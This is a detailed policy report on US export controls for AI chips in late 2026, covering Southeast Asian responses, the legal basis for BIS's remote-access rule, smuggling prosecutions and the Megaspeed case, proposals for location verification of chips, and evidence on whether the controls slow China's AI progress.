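Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that Singapore's government announced within hours that it was studying the rule and talking to American officials about how to secure "trusted access for Singapore companies". Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, was more accommodating, telling CNBC that Thailand did not want to be a transit point for goods going from the United States to China and would examine data centers more closely. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports that Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects on investment.

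Malaysia had begun to tighten its own oversight before the rule came out. Its trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such records would not identify the tenants, but they could help verify what operators tell chip sellers, because a data center that claims to run 4,000 chips should use a corresponding amount of power.

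None of these governments publicly refused to cooperate, perhaps because the United States has threatened to penalize countries that tolerate evasion. The Dutch objected much more strongly to American plans for ASML, but ASML makes machines the United States can't easily replace, whereas Southeast Asia's data centers depend on American chips.

Regional cloud providers that rely on Chinese customers have the most to lose. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, he explains why uncertainty is the larger problem for now: "If you can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits." Companies that rent from American cloud providers should be less affected, which gives customers a reason to move to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Garekar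 describes the result as a two-tier market.

A two-tier market has a security justification if BIS can inspect and punish American companies more easily than foreign ones. But the exception depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on how well it checks its customers, so a Singaporean operator that checks carefully needs a license for chips that an American operator can receive without one even if it checks poorly.

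Supporters of tighter controls had wanted action on rentals for some time. In June 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, said that China should not be able to avoid export controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". He and Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The November rule places far stricter requirements on foreign data centers, but a voluntary system could also draw reports from providers in the United States, where the rule doesn't apply.

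### Does BIS have the legal power?

ECRA gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology, but it doesn't mention remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list, so that BIS could require licenses for it and punish violations. This power would apply where the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee and has not become law.

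FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) supports the bill as a way to stop adversaries from accessing chips they can't lawfully acquire. BIS had also supported it, apparently because it thought it needed more authority. WilmerHale therefore considers it unclear whether the existing statute supports every part of the November rule. A bill Congress considered in 2026 is weak evidence of what a 2018 law means, but having asked for the power makes it awkward for BIS to claim later that it already had it.

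BIS's position is strongest when a seller ships new chips. The sale is an export or a transfer, and BIS has long been able to require a license based on how the buyer will use a product. BIS also has a reasonable argument about the expanding customer in Johor, if renting to that customer changes the chips' end use or end user. But the 2009 opinion treated remote computing as a service by the data center, and a court might conclude that the data center remains the user.

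The 90-day deadline is harder to defend. A data center that keeps serving the same Chinese customer with the same chips exports nothing, so it is unclear what the license would authorize. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition applies. This may be why the stated consequence is a restriction on future chips, which BIS can impose without proving that the past service was illegal.

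BIS also argues that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered chips for a data center if a Chinese company bought them indirectly or used more than half of the data center's computing power. Under this reading, the older control would apply in the Johor example if the Chinese-owned company rented more than 2,000 of the 4,000 H200s. BIS advises companies to report their own past violations.

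Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable", and Garekar reports that serving Chinese technology companies from Southeast Asian data centers was legal until the new rule. BIS could answer that the 2009 opinion protected the company providing the service, while the 2023 rule applied to the company shipping the chips. These positions are compatible, but BIS did not explicitly state the second when operators were deciding whom to serve, so a company facing a fine could argue that it had no fair warning.

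Congress may settle the question for future rentals without passing the Remote Access Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defense bill, includes provisions against Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, according to Eastland. Those provisions would give BIS clearer legal support for restricting that use from the day they became law, but would not necessarily decide whether a data center that relied on the old guidance in 2024 had broken the rules.

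## How are the controls enforced, and how much gets through?

BIS relies on exporters to apply most of its rules. An AI chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a data center before any official looks at it, so the seller is usually the first to check the buyer.

Prosecutors in Taiwan described these checks in August 2026, when they charged nine people over servers that the American company Super Micro had built with Nvidia's B300 chips. A buyer had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆* (2026). It also had to sign statements, often called end-use certificates, about who would use the servers and for what, and it could not resell them. Nvidia and Super Micro both reviewed the paperwork. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that company staff also had to visit the site for orders of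 about eight servers or more.

The people who carry out these checks may want the sale to go through. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave the checks to local salespeople. In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors accuse an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees of helping the buyers, and say the Super Micro employees earned sales bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000.

BIS can inspect goods after delivery, but it has few people to do so. Congress gave the bureau about $191 million for fiscal year 2024 to cover enforcement, rule-writing and license reviews. American companies exported roughly $2 trillion of goods that year, so BIS had less than ten cents for every $1,000 of exports, although most exports don't need a license. The bureau had fewer than 600 employees, and a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Its budget has since grown,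 but so has its work, because the November 2026 rule added license requirements for more countries.

Customs officers can stop a shipment at the border. In the August case, Taiwanese customs seized 56 of the 130 servers, but the other 74 had already reached China, according to the prosecutors. Once a shipment gets through, only criminal law is left, and it works best against people an American court can reach. Other countries may not treat the export as a crime. Taiwan doesn't, so its prosecutors charged the defendants with breach of trust, forgery and embezzlement, according to CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case*. Singapore charged three men with fraud in a separate case.

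The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information leads to, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Since BIS can fine a company twice the value of an illegal sale, an employee who exposed a $50 million sale could in principle receive $10 million to $30 million, far more than the bonuses in the Taiwanese case.

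### The main cases

The US Justice Department has brought about six chip smuggling cases. The table includes the largest ones, along with the Taiwanese prosecution and the investigation of Megaspeed. It draws on the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* for the Texas case, its *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* for the Super Micro case, and the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) for the California case.

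| Case | Amount | Charges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | At least $160 million in H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | Smuggling and unlawful export | Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; two other men face conspiracy charges |
| Super Micro, New York | At least $510 million in servers allegedly diverted | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States | One of three defendants pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
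| Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million in hardware | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, conspiracy to launder money | Police arrested the owner, Greg Lui, in October 2026 |
| Taiwan | 74 servers, worth roughly $40 million | Breach of trust, forgery, embezzlement | Nine people charged in August 2026; two confessed |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | No official figure | None so far | Criminal investigation; on the Entity List since November 2026 |

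The Texas case has come closest to being proven. Hsu admitted to smuggling and unlawful exports, and US authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. The charges against the other two men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, are still allegations. Some of the chips were H200s, which Trump agreed to let China buy the same week the Justice Department announced the case. Exporting H200s to China still requires a license, so Trump's decision doesn't excuse Hsu.

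The $2.5 billion often reported in the Super Micro case is the value of the servers that a Southeast Asian company bought between 2024 and 2025, allegedly at the defendants' direction. The indictment gives a narrower figure for diversion, at least $510 million in a few weeks of April and May 2025, more than two and a half times BIS's budget for all of 2024. Prosecutors say the defendants deceived Super Micro's auditors and a Commerce Department inspector.

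Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea doesn't establish the guilt of the other two defendants. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Ruei-Tsang Chang, who managed sales in Taiwan, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case in March. Super Micro is not a defendant. Taiwan hasn't accused Super Micro or Nvidia of wrongdoing (The Business Times, *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*).

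Judges can impose sentences far below the 20-year maximum. In June 2026 a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Taiwanese prosecutors put the profit on the 74 servers at $21.2 million, or about $287,000 each. A smuggler who expected that much money and thought arrest was unlikely might risk a short sentence.

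### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, joined Nvidia's cloud partner program in 2023 and named Alibaba as one of its main partners. US authorities began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List, all with a presumption of denial, on November 23, 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own list.

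BIS can list a company because of the risk it poses, without proving that it broke the law. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which says it complies with US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). GZERO Media describes an allegation that some of Megaspeed's servers ended up at a technology company in Shanghai.

Lawmakers want to know why the listing took so long. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department's investigation moved to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Democrats have opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence. The Justice Department normally leads criminal cases, so the timing alone doesn't prove that Nvidia interfered. BIS had not added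 any company to the Entity List since October 2025, so the delay may also reflect a broader reluctance to use the list.

In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). He said the smuggling occurred among the customers of Nvidia's customers' customers, and that Nvidia had complied with the law and never knowingly diverted chips.

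Huang also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed, many of which sat in boxes for weeks or months before installation. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, Huang said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed didn't want every box checked. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list.

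Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying when he said that Nvidia had counted all of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her accusation rests partly on press reports that some of the chips had turned up in Shanghai, which investigators have not publicly confirmed. Huang's admission is significant because Nvidia had denied the problem for so long, but he didn't estimate its size. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify on December 17 and that the committee has authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't appear.

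### How many chips reach China?

The four cases with dollar figures add up to about $1 billion. According to an indictment in the California case, an order for 27 H100 servers was priced at about $7.6 million. The 74 newer servers in the Taiwanese case were worth roughly $40 million. If each server held the usual eight chips, those prices come to about $35,000 and $68,000 per chip, and $1 billion would buy between 15,000 and 28,000 chips. Some of that hardware never reached China, and a court could reject some of the charges, but the total also leaves out any smuggling that investigators haven't found.

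The Financial Times instead examined sales contracts and company filings and interviewed people in the trade. It found that about $1 billion in Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. This would be roughly as much as the four cases together, in far less time. The newspaper's figure and the Super Micro indictment cover overlapping months and may count some of the same servers. If the indictment is right, though, a single group moved half the newspaper's total in a few weeks, so that total is plausible. Multiplying it by four could overstate the annual figure, because the United States had just restricted the H20, which probably pushed up demand for smuggled chips.

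The widest estimate comes from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied largely on press reports and other public evidence, so they had to judge how much smuggling such evidence misses. An official who believed the low figure could leave smuggling to ordinary police work, but the high figure would mean that the controls had a large gap.

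Other evidence confirms that smuggling happens but gives little indication of its scale. Chinese universities and research institutes bought restricted Nvidia chips in 2025 and 2026, according to public records that GZERO Media cites. Senator Mike Rounds's office says reports have identified at least eight smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. Rounds sponsors the whistleblower bill, so he has a reason to emphasize large numbers.

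Nvidia has an interest in playing down smuggling. In October 2026 it described the diversion that authorities and journalists had found as insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. Even if that is true of the known cases, it doesn't account for undetected shipments. Chipmakers have had no duty to report missing chips comparable to car companies' duty to report certain crashes to a federal agency.

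### How a chip can show where it is

An inspector in a warehouse has to decide whether the machines there are the ones on the invoice. Location verification would put the question to the chip itself. The most widely discussed version works as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret digital key in each chip. Nvidia already does this with the H100.
2. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number over the internet.
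3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the result.
4. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip answered, and measures how long the answer took.
5. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the server can calculate the greatest possible distance to the chip.

The random number is different each time, so an old answer is useless. The distance limit is

maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

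The formula divides by two because the signal has to travel both ways. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Johor, Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore gets its answer in 6 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the chip is at most

300 × 6 ÷ 2 = 900 kilometers away.

Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. A signal would need at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back, so the chip can't be in Hainan. It is probably much closer than 900 kilometers, since light travels about a third slower in optical fiber and the chip needs some time to sign its response.

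A slow response is much less informative. If it took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 kilometers of the server, an area that includes both Johor and most of China. The chip might be in China, or the network in Johor might be congested. The server could repeat the test until it got a faster response, and servers in other places could narrow the area. A chip that is switched off or in its box can't respond at all. Location verification therefore wouldn't have shown what was in Megaspeed's unopened boxes, but if thousands of chips had failed to respond for months, that would have been a good reason to ask about them.

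The method needs few new parts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate by researchers Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Transformer reports that developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

Ansari's paper rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, "requires R&D" that it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" that it is only a concept. These are the ratings most relevant to chip smuggling:

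| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centers | Currently deployable |
| Analysis of trade data for suspicious flows | Currently deployable |
| Registry that follows each chip from factory to disposal | Near-term |
| Location checks through software | Near-term |
| Location checks built into tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
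| Disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
| Limiting how chips connect to one another | Speculative |

Ansari based the ratings on published research, not new tests, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. The difference between the two location checks matters because a software check may be enough against a commercial reseller, but a government with its own laboratories and physical possession of the chips is much harder to stop. Ansari doubts that any chip could be completely tamper-proof against such a government, and argues for hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use.

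### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor the performance of their chips in different data centers. The company confirmed that the software could identify which country the chips were in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling. On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require its customers outside the United States that are "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use the software, according to Eastland. The software will let the US government audit the locations of their processors.

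This covers customers like Megaspeed, but not every foreign buyer. Nvidia also sets the terms and could change them. According to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*, Nvidia has also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and told its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

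The Chip Security Act would require such checks by law. Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information that chips had reached forbidden users. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Like the AI Overwatch Act, it is due to become law as part of the annual defense bill, if Congress passes that bill.

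The act's effect would depend on which methods the Commerce Department accepted. The text that Infobae describes allows location signals from the chips, inspections of buyers' sites, or sworn statements by companies. If Commerce accepted a sworn statement alone, the act would add little to the end-use certificates that buyers already sign.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling it new, untested and potentially unworkable. Democratic congressman Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The company's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence, because it suggests that at least some form of tracking works on a commercial scale.

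Cost is a more limited objection. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) notes that the act could bring Nvidia new compliance costs and reporting duties. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded that location signals would be the cheapest of the permitted methods. The $1 million estimate for landmark servers also seems low, since it equals the price of two $500,000 AI servers. But it doesn't cover the staff who would have to find out why a chip had stopped responding.

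Critics also worry about security. Nvidia has argued that hidden controls and "kill switches" would give hackers a way into its chips, and Chinese officials have raised similar suspicions about American hardware. Supporters usually reply that a location check only signs a number and can't shut a chip down, and the Chip Security Act would not require chipmakers to disable diverted chips. This answers the objection about kill switches better than the general one about hackers, since any software that answers outside requests gives attackers something to study.

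A timing check shows which chip answered and roughly how far away it is, but not what it is computing, so it intrudes less on privacy than an inspector walking through the building. Fleet Intelligence raises more privacy questions because it also monitors performance, which customers may consider confidential. A law could let the government receive only a chip's identity and country.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a valid license to operate and to verify it before connecting. This could make smuggled chips useless, which location checks cannot do. But the security objection would be much stronger, because a stolen key or a mistaken decision could also shut down lawful users' computers, such as a hospital's. Ansari expects the main obstacle to be political, because many governments would refuse to depend on chips that another country could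 turn off.

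## Do the chip controls achieve their aims?

BIS cites China's military modernization and human rights abuses as its reasons for the chip controls. Other officials have set broader goals. In September 2022, a few weeks before the first rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. The controls on chipmaking machines also aim to limit what China can make for itself. The controls can achieve one of these goals and not another. For example, the United States could build a large lead in computing power without slowing China's missile programs.

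| Aim | Evidence of success | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit military use | China delays or drops weapons and intelligence projects for lack of chips | The projects are secret |
| Slow China's most advanced AI | Chinese models fall further behind or arrive late | Chinese developers can learn from American models |
| Keep a US lead in compute | The gap in usable computing power grows | Smuggled and rented chips are hard to count |
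| Limit China's chip industry | Chinese factories make few chips, and slow ones | The controls also bring those factories customers |

### How much compute does China have?

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. These figures are based on customs records and estimates of domestic production. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, citing the same research, puts the American share of each year's new compute at 60 to 63 percent from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, but they were slower on average.

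Customs records show where a chip went, not who uses it. If ByteDance rents a data center in Malaysia, the chips in it count as Malaysian. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead estimates all the computing power that Chinese companies can use, in H100 equivalents.

| Source of compute | Median estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
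| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figures for legal purchases and Chinese chips come mostly from company reports and Epoch AI's sales data. For rented chips and those smuggled in 2025, ChinaTalk ran simulations that repeatedly drew a value for each unknown from a plausible range and recorded the spread of the totals. The results are sensitive to new information. When US prosecutors announced the Super Micro case, ChinaTalk's median for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's median for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000.

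The total of 2.8 million is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimated the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide. A second ChinaTalk article reached the same total by estimating demand. It estimated that running China's AI services and training its models would take at least 558,000 H100 equivalents, then assumed that only 20 percent of the country's chips are working at a given moment. This agreement gives the total limited support, because the second estimate depends heavily on the assumed percentage. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their own figures for China as lower bounds because they could count only verified systems.

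The American lead is large in all the estimates. It also exists between individual data centers, which matters for training. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

### What Chinese chipmakers produce

According to Epoch AI, Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects the total computing power of the chips Huawei produces in 2026 to be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. It expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

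Part of the trouble is manufacturing. SMIC makes the Ascend 950's processors without extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Netherlands won't let ASML sell to China. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a think tank's estimate that only about 26 percent of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometer process work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. A factory with SMIC's yield has to process more than three times as many wafers to produce the same number of working chips.

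Memory is a tighter limit. In November 2026 no Chinese company could yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), although CXMT had reportedly begun early runs of one type. Huawei ships memory of its own design but won't say who makes it. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about China and predicts that it will become largely independent in AI processors in 2027 or 2028.

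Some early Chinese AI chips used processor dies made outside China. Huawei used shell companies to obtain about 3 million dies from TSMC in 2024, enough for roughly 1.4 million finished chips, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Sales figures from that period therefore overstate what Chinese factories could produce.

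The research firm TrendForce nevertheless expects shipments of high-end Chinese AI chips to grow 83 percent in 2026, to 5 million. Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market vary widely. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026) cites a report by IDC, another research firm, that Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in China in the first half of 2026, or 34 percent of the market. In May, Jensen Huang had put Nvidia's share at zero. IDC may be counting chips that reached China through other channels or that Nvidia had sold earlier, but the discrepancy is a reason to distrust precise market-share figures.

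### How far behind are Chinese models?

China's leading developers publish the weights of many of their models, so comparisons of open-weight and closed models largely compare Chinese models with American ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open model, Raschka counted back from the date its weights became public to the first day that a publicly available closed model had matched its score. The scores come from an index in *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The index uses a method from exam design to combine many tests, allowing for the difficulty of each question.

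The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released the weights on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. Claude Fable 5.2 led on that date with 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

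Other methods give longer lags. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* repeated Raschka's kind of comparison for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and averaged the results. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide to ordinary use.

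The comparisons leave out the best models on both sides. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claimed the model rivaled those from Anthropic and OpenAI, but kept its weights private, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Raschka's open-weight ranking therefore doesn't include it.

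The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It compared the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that models complete with a 50% success rate. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla found that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, a 4.4-month lead means closed models can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.7, times as long as open models can. If progress were twice as fast, the same lead would mean tasks about three times as long. Mozilla, which promotes open models, also found that open models were improving faster than closed ones.

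Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, wrote in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that it was surprising Chinese developers hadn't fallen further behind with so much less compute. One explanation is distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors chip controls, calculated that the American advantage in training compute, about 16 to 1, would give a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead roughly in half. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that distillation from Claude contributed to Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, but was far from the whole explanation. Chip controls can't stop distillation, because it requires only access to an American model.

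### The case that the controls work

Chinese developers have complained about the controls. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek later delayed a model because of trouble with Huawei's chips, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

Prices also point to a shortage. In the summer of 2026 Chinese companies raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent in two months, according to Reuters reporting in CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). The price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of these chips in 2026 and still expected to fall short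 of demand. If ChinaTalk's estimate is right, Chinese companies also rent more than a third of their compute abroad, which they would have less reason to do if they could easily buy good chips at home.

Supporters can also point to how much American sales would add to China's chip supply. Lewis (2026), in *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, reports that the Center for a New American Security estimated that Huawei would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026 and that the January rule's cap would allow sales of about 900,000. Selling the full amount would have brought the combined supply that year to more than three times Huawei's output alone. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that the controls should stay because Huawei can't catch Nvidia.

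The controls may not have caused the gap in compute. The United States was already receiving about 60 percent of new AI compute in 2022, and its companies have far more money to spend. Goldman Sachs projected that the largest American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for China's major players, according to Heffernan. That 7.5 to 1 ratio is close to the 7 to 1 ratio in compute since 2022, so spending alone could account for a gap of about that size. High memory prices also affect buyers worldwide, not only in China.

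But Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips. The applications to ship 3.4 million American chips to China in about six months suggest that buyers had plans for them. The controls probably explain part of the compute gap, but perhaps not most of it. They explain more of the weakness of Chinese chip production, because SMIC's low yields and the lack of domestic memory are hard to attribute to a shortage of money or customers.

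### The case that they backfire

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. TrendForce expects Chinese chips to take nearly 90 percent of the country's market for high-end AI chips in 2026, up from 45 percent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion. DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run well on Huawei's chips and gave Huawei early access that it didn't give Nvidia. Each such model makes Chinese developers less dependent on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform.

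A larger share doesn't necessarily mean more chips. If Chinese shipments grow by 83 percent while their share of the market doubles, the whole market must shrink by about 8 percent:

1.83 × 45 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.92

China's computing power could still grow, because many of the Nvidia chips it bought in 2025 were H20s, which do arithmetic more slowly than an Ascend 950.

The Institute for Progress replies that equipment controls, not a lack of customers, limit Huawei's output, and that Beijing would steer buyers toward Chinese chips anyway. Chinese regulators have told new data centers with state funding to use only domestic chips. A forecast by the investment bank Bernstein, reported in ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*, fits the first claim. Bernstein expects Huawei to take 55 to 60 percent of the Chinese market in 2026 without H200 sales and 45 to 48 percent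 with them. The lower share is compatible with Huawei losing no sales, because if Huawei and the other suppliers sold as much as before and the H200s only enlarged the market, Huawei's share would fall even further, to about 42 percent.

Export controls can also backfire by pushing engineers to find savings that rivals with more chips overlook. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s and adapted its methods to the limits of that hardware. But DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American developers can apply them to far more chips. The H800 also matched the H100 at arithmetic, so DeepSeek's success with it is better evidence that the export threshold was badly drawn than that a company can do well without advanced chips.

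Efficiency also limits how long any advantage in compute can last. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A developer with one-sixteenth of the compute and the same methods could match today's best model after

log 16 ÷ log *r* years,

where *r* is that yearly factor. At 3 the wait is about 30 months, and at 60 it is about 8. Chip controls therefore delay a given ability and don't deny it permanently. Whether a delay of one or two years is worth the cost depends on what the United States does with the time, and on how much faster AI itself makes research.

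The economic objection is that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research. China's AI chip market was worth about $20.4 billion in 2025, by Bernstein's estimate, and Nvidia and Huawei each took about 40 percent of it. Bernstein expects the market to reach $88 billion in 2028. If Nvidia then had the 66 percent share it held in 2024, its sales there would be about $58 billion a year. That is only about 13 percent of its annualized data center sales in the fall of 2026.

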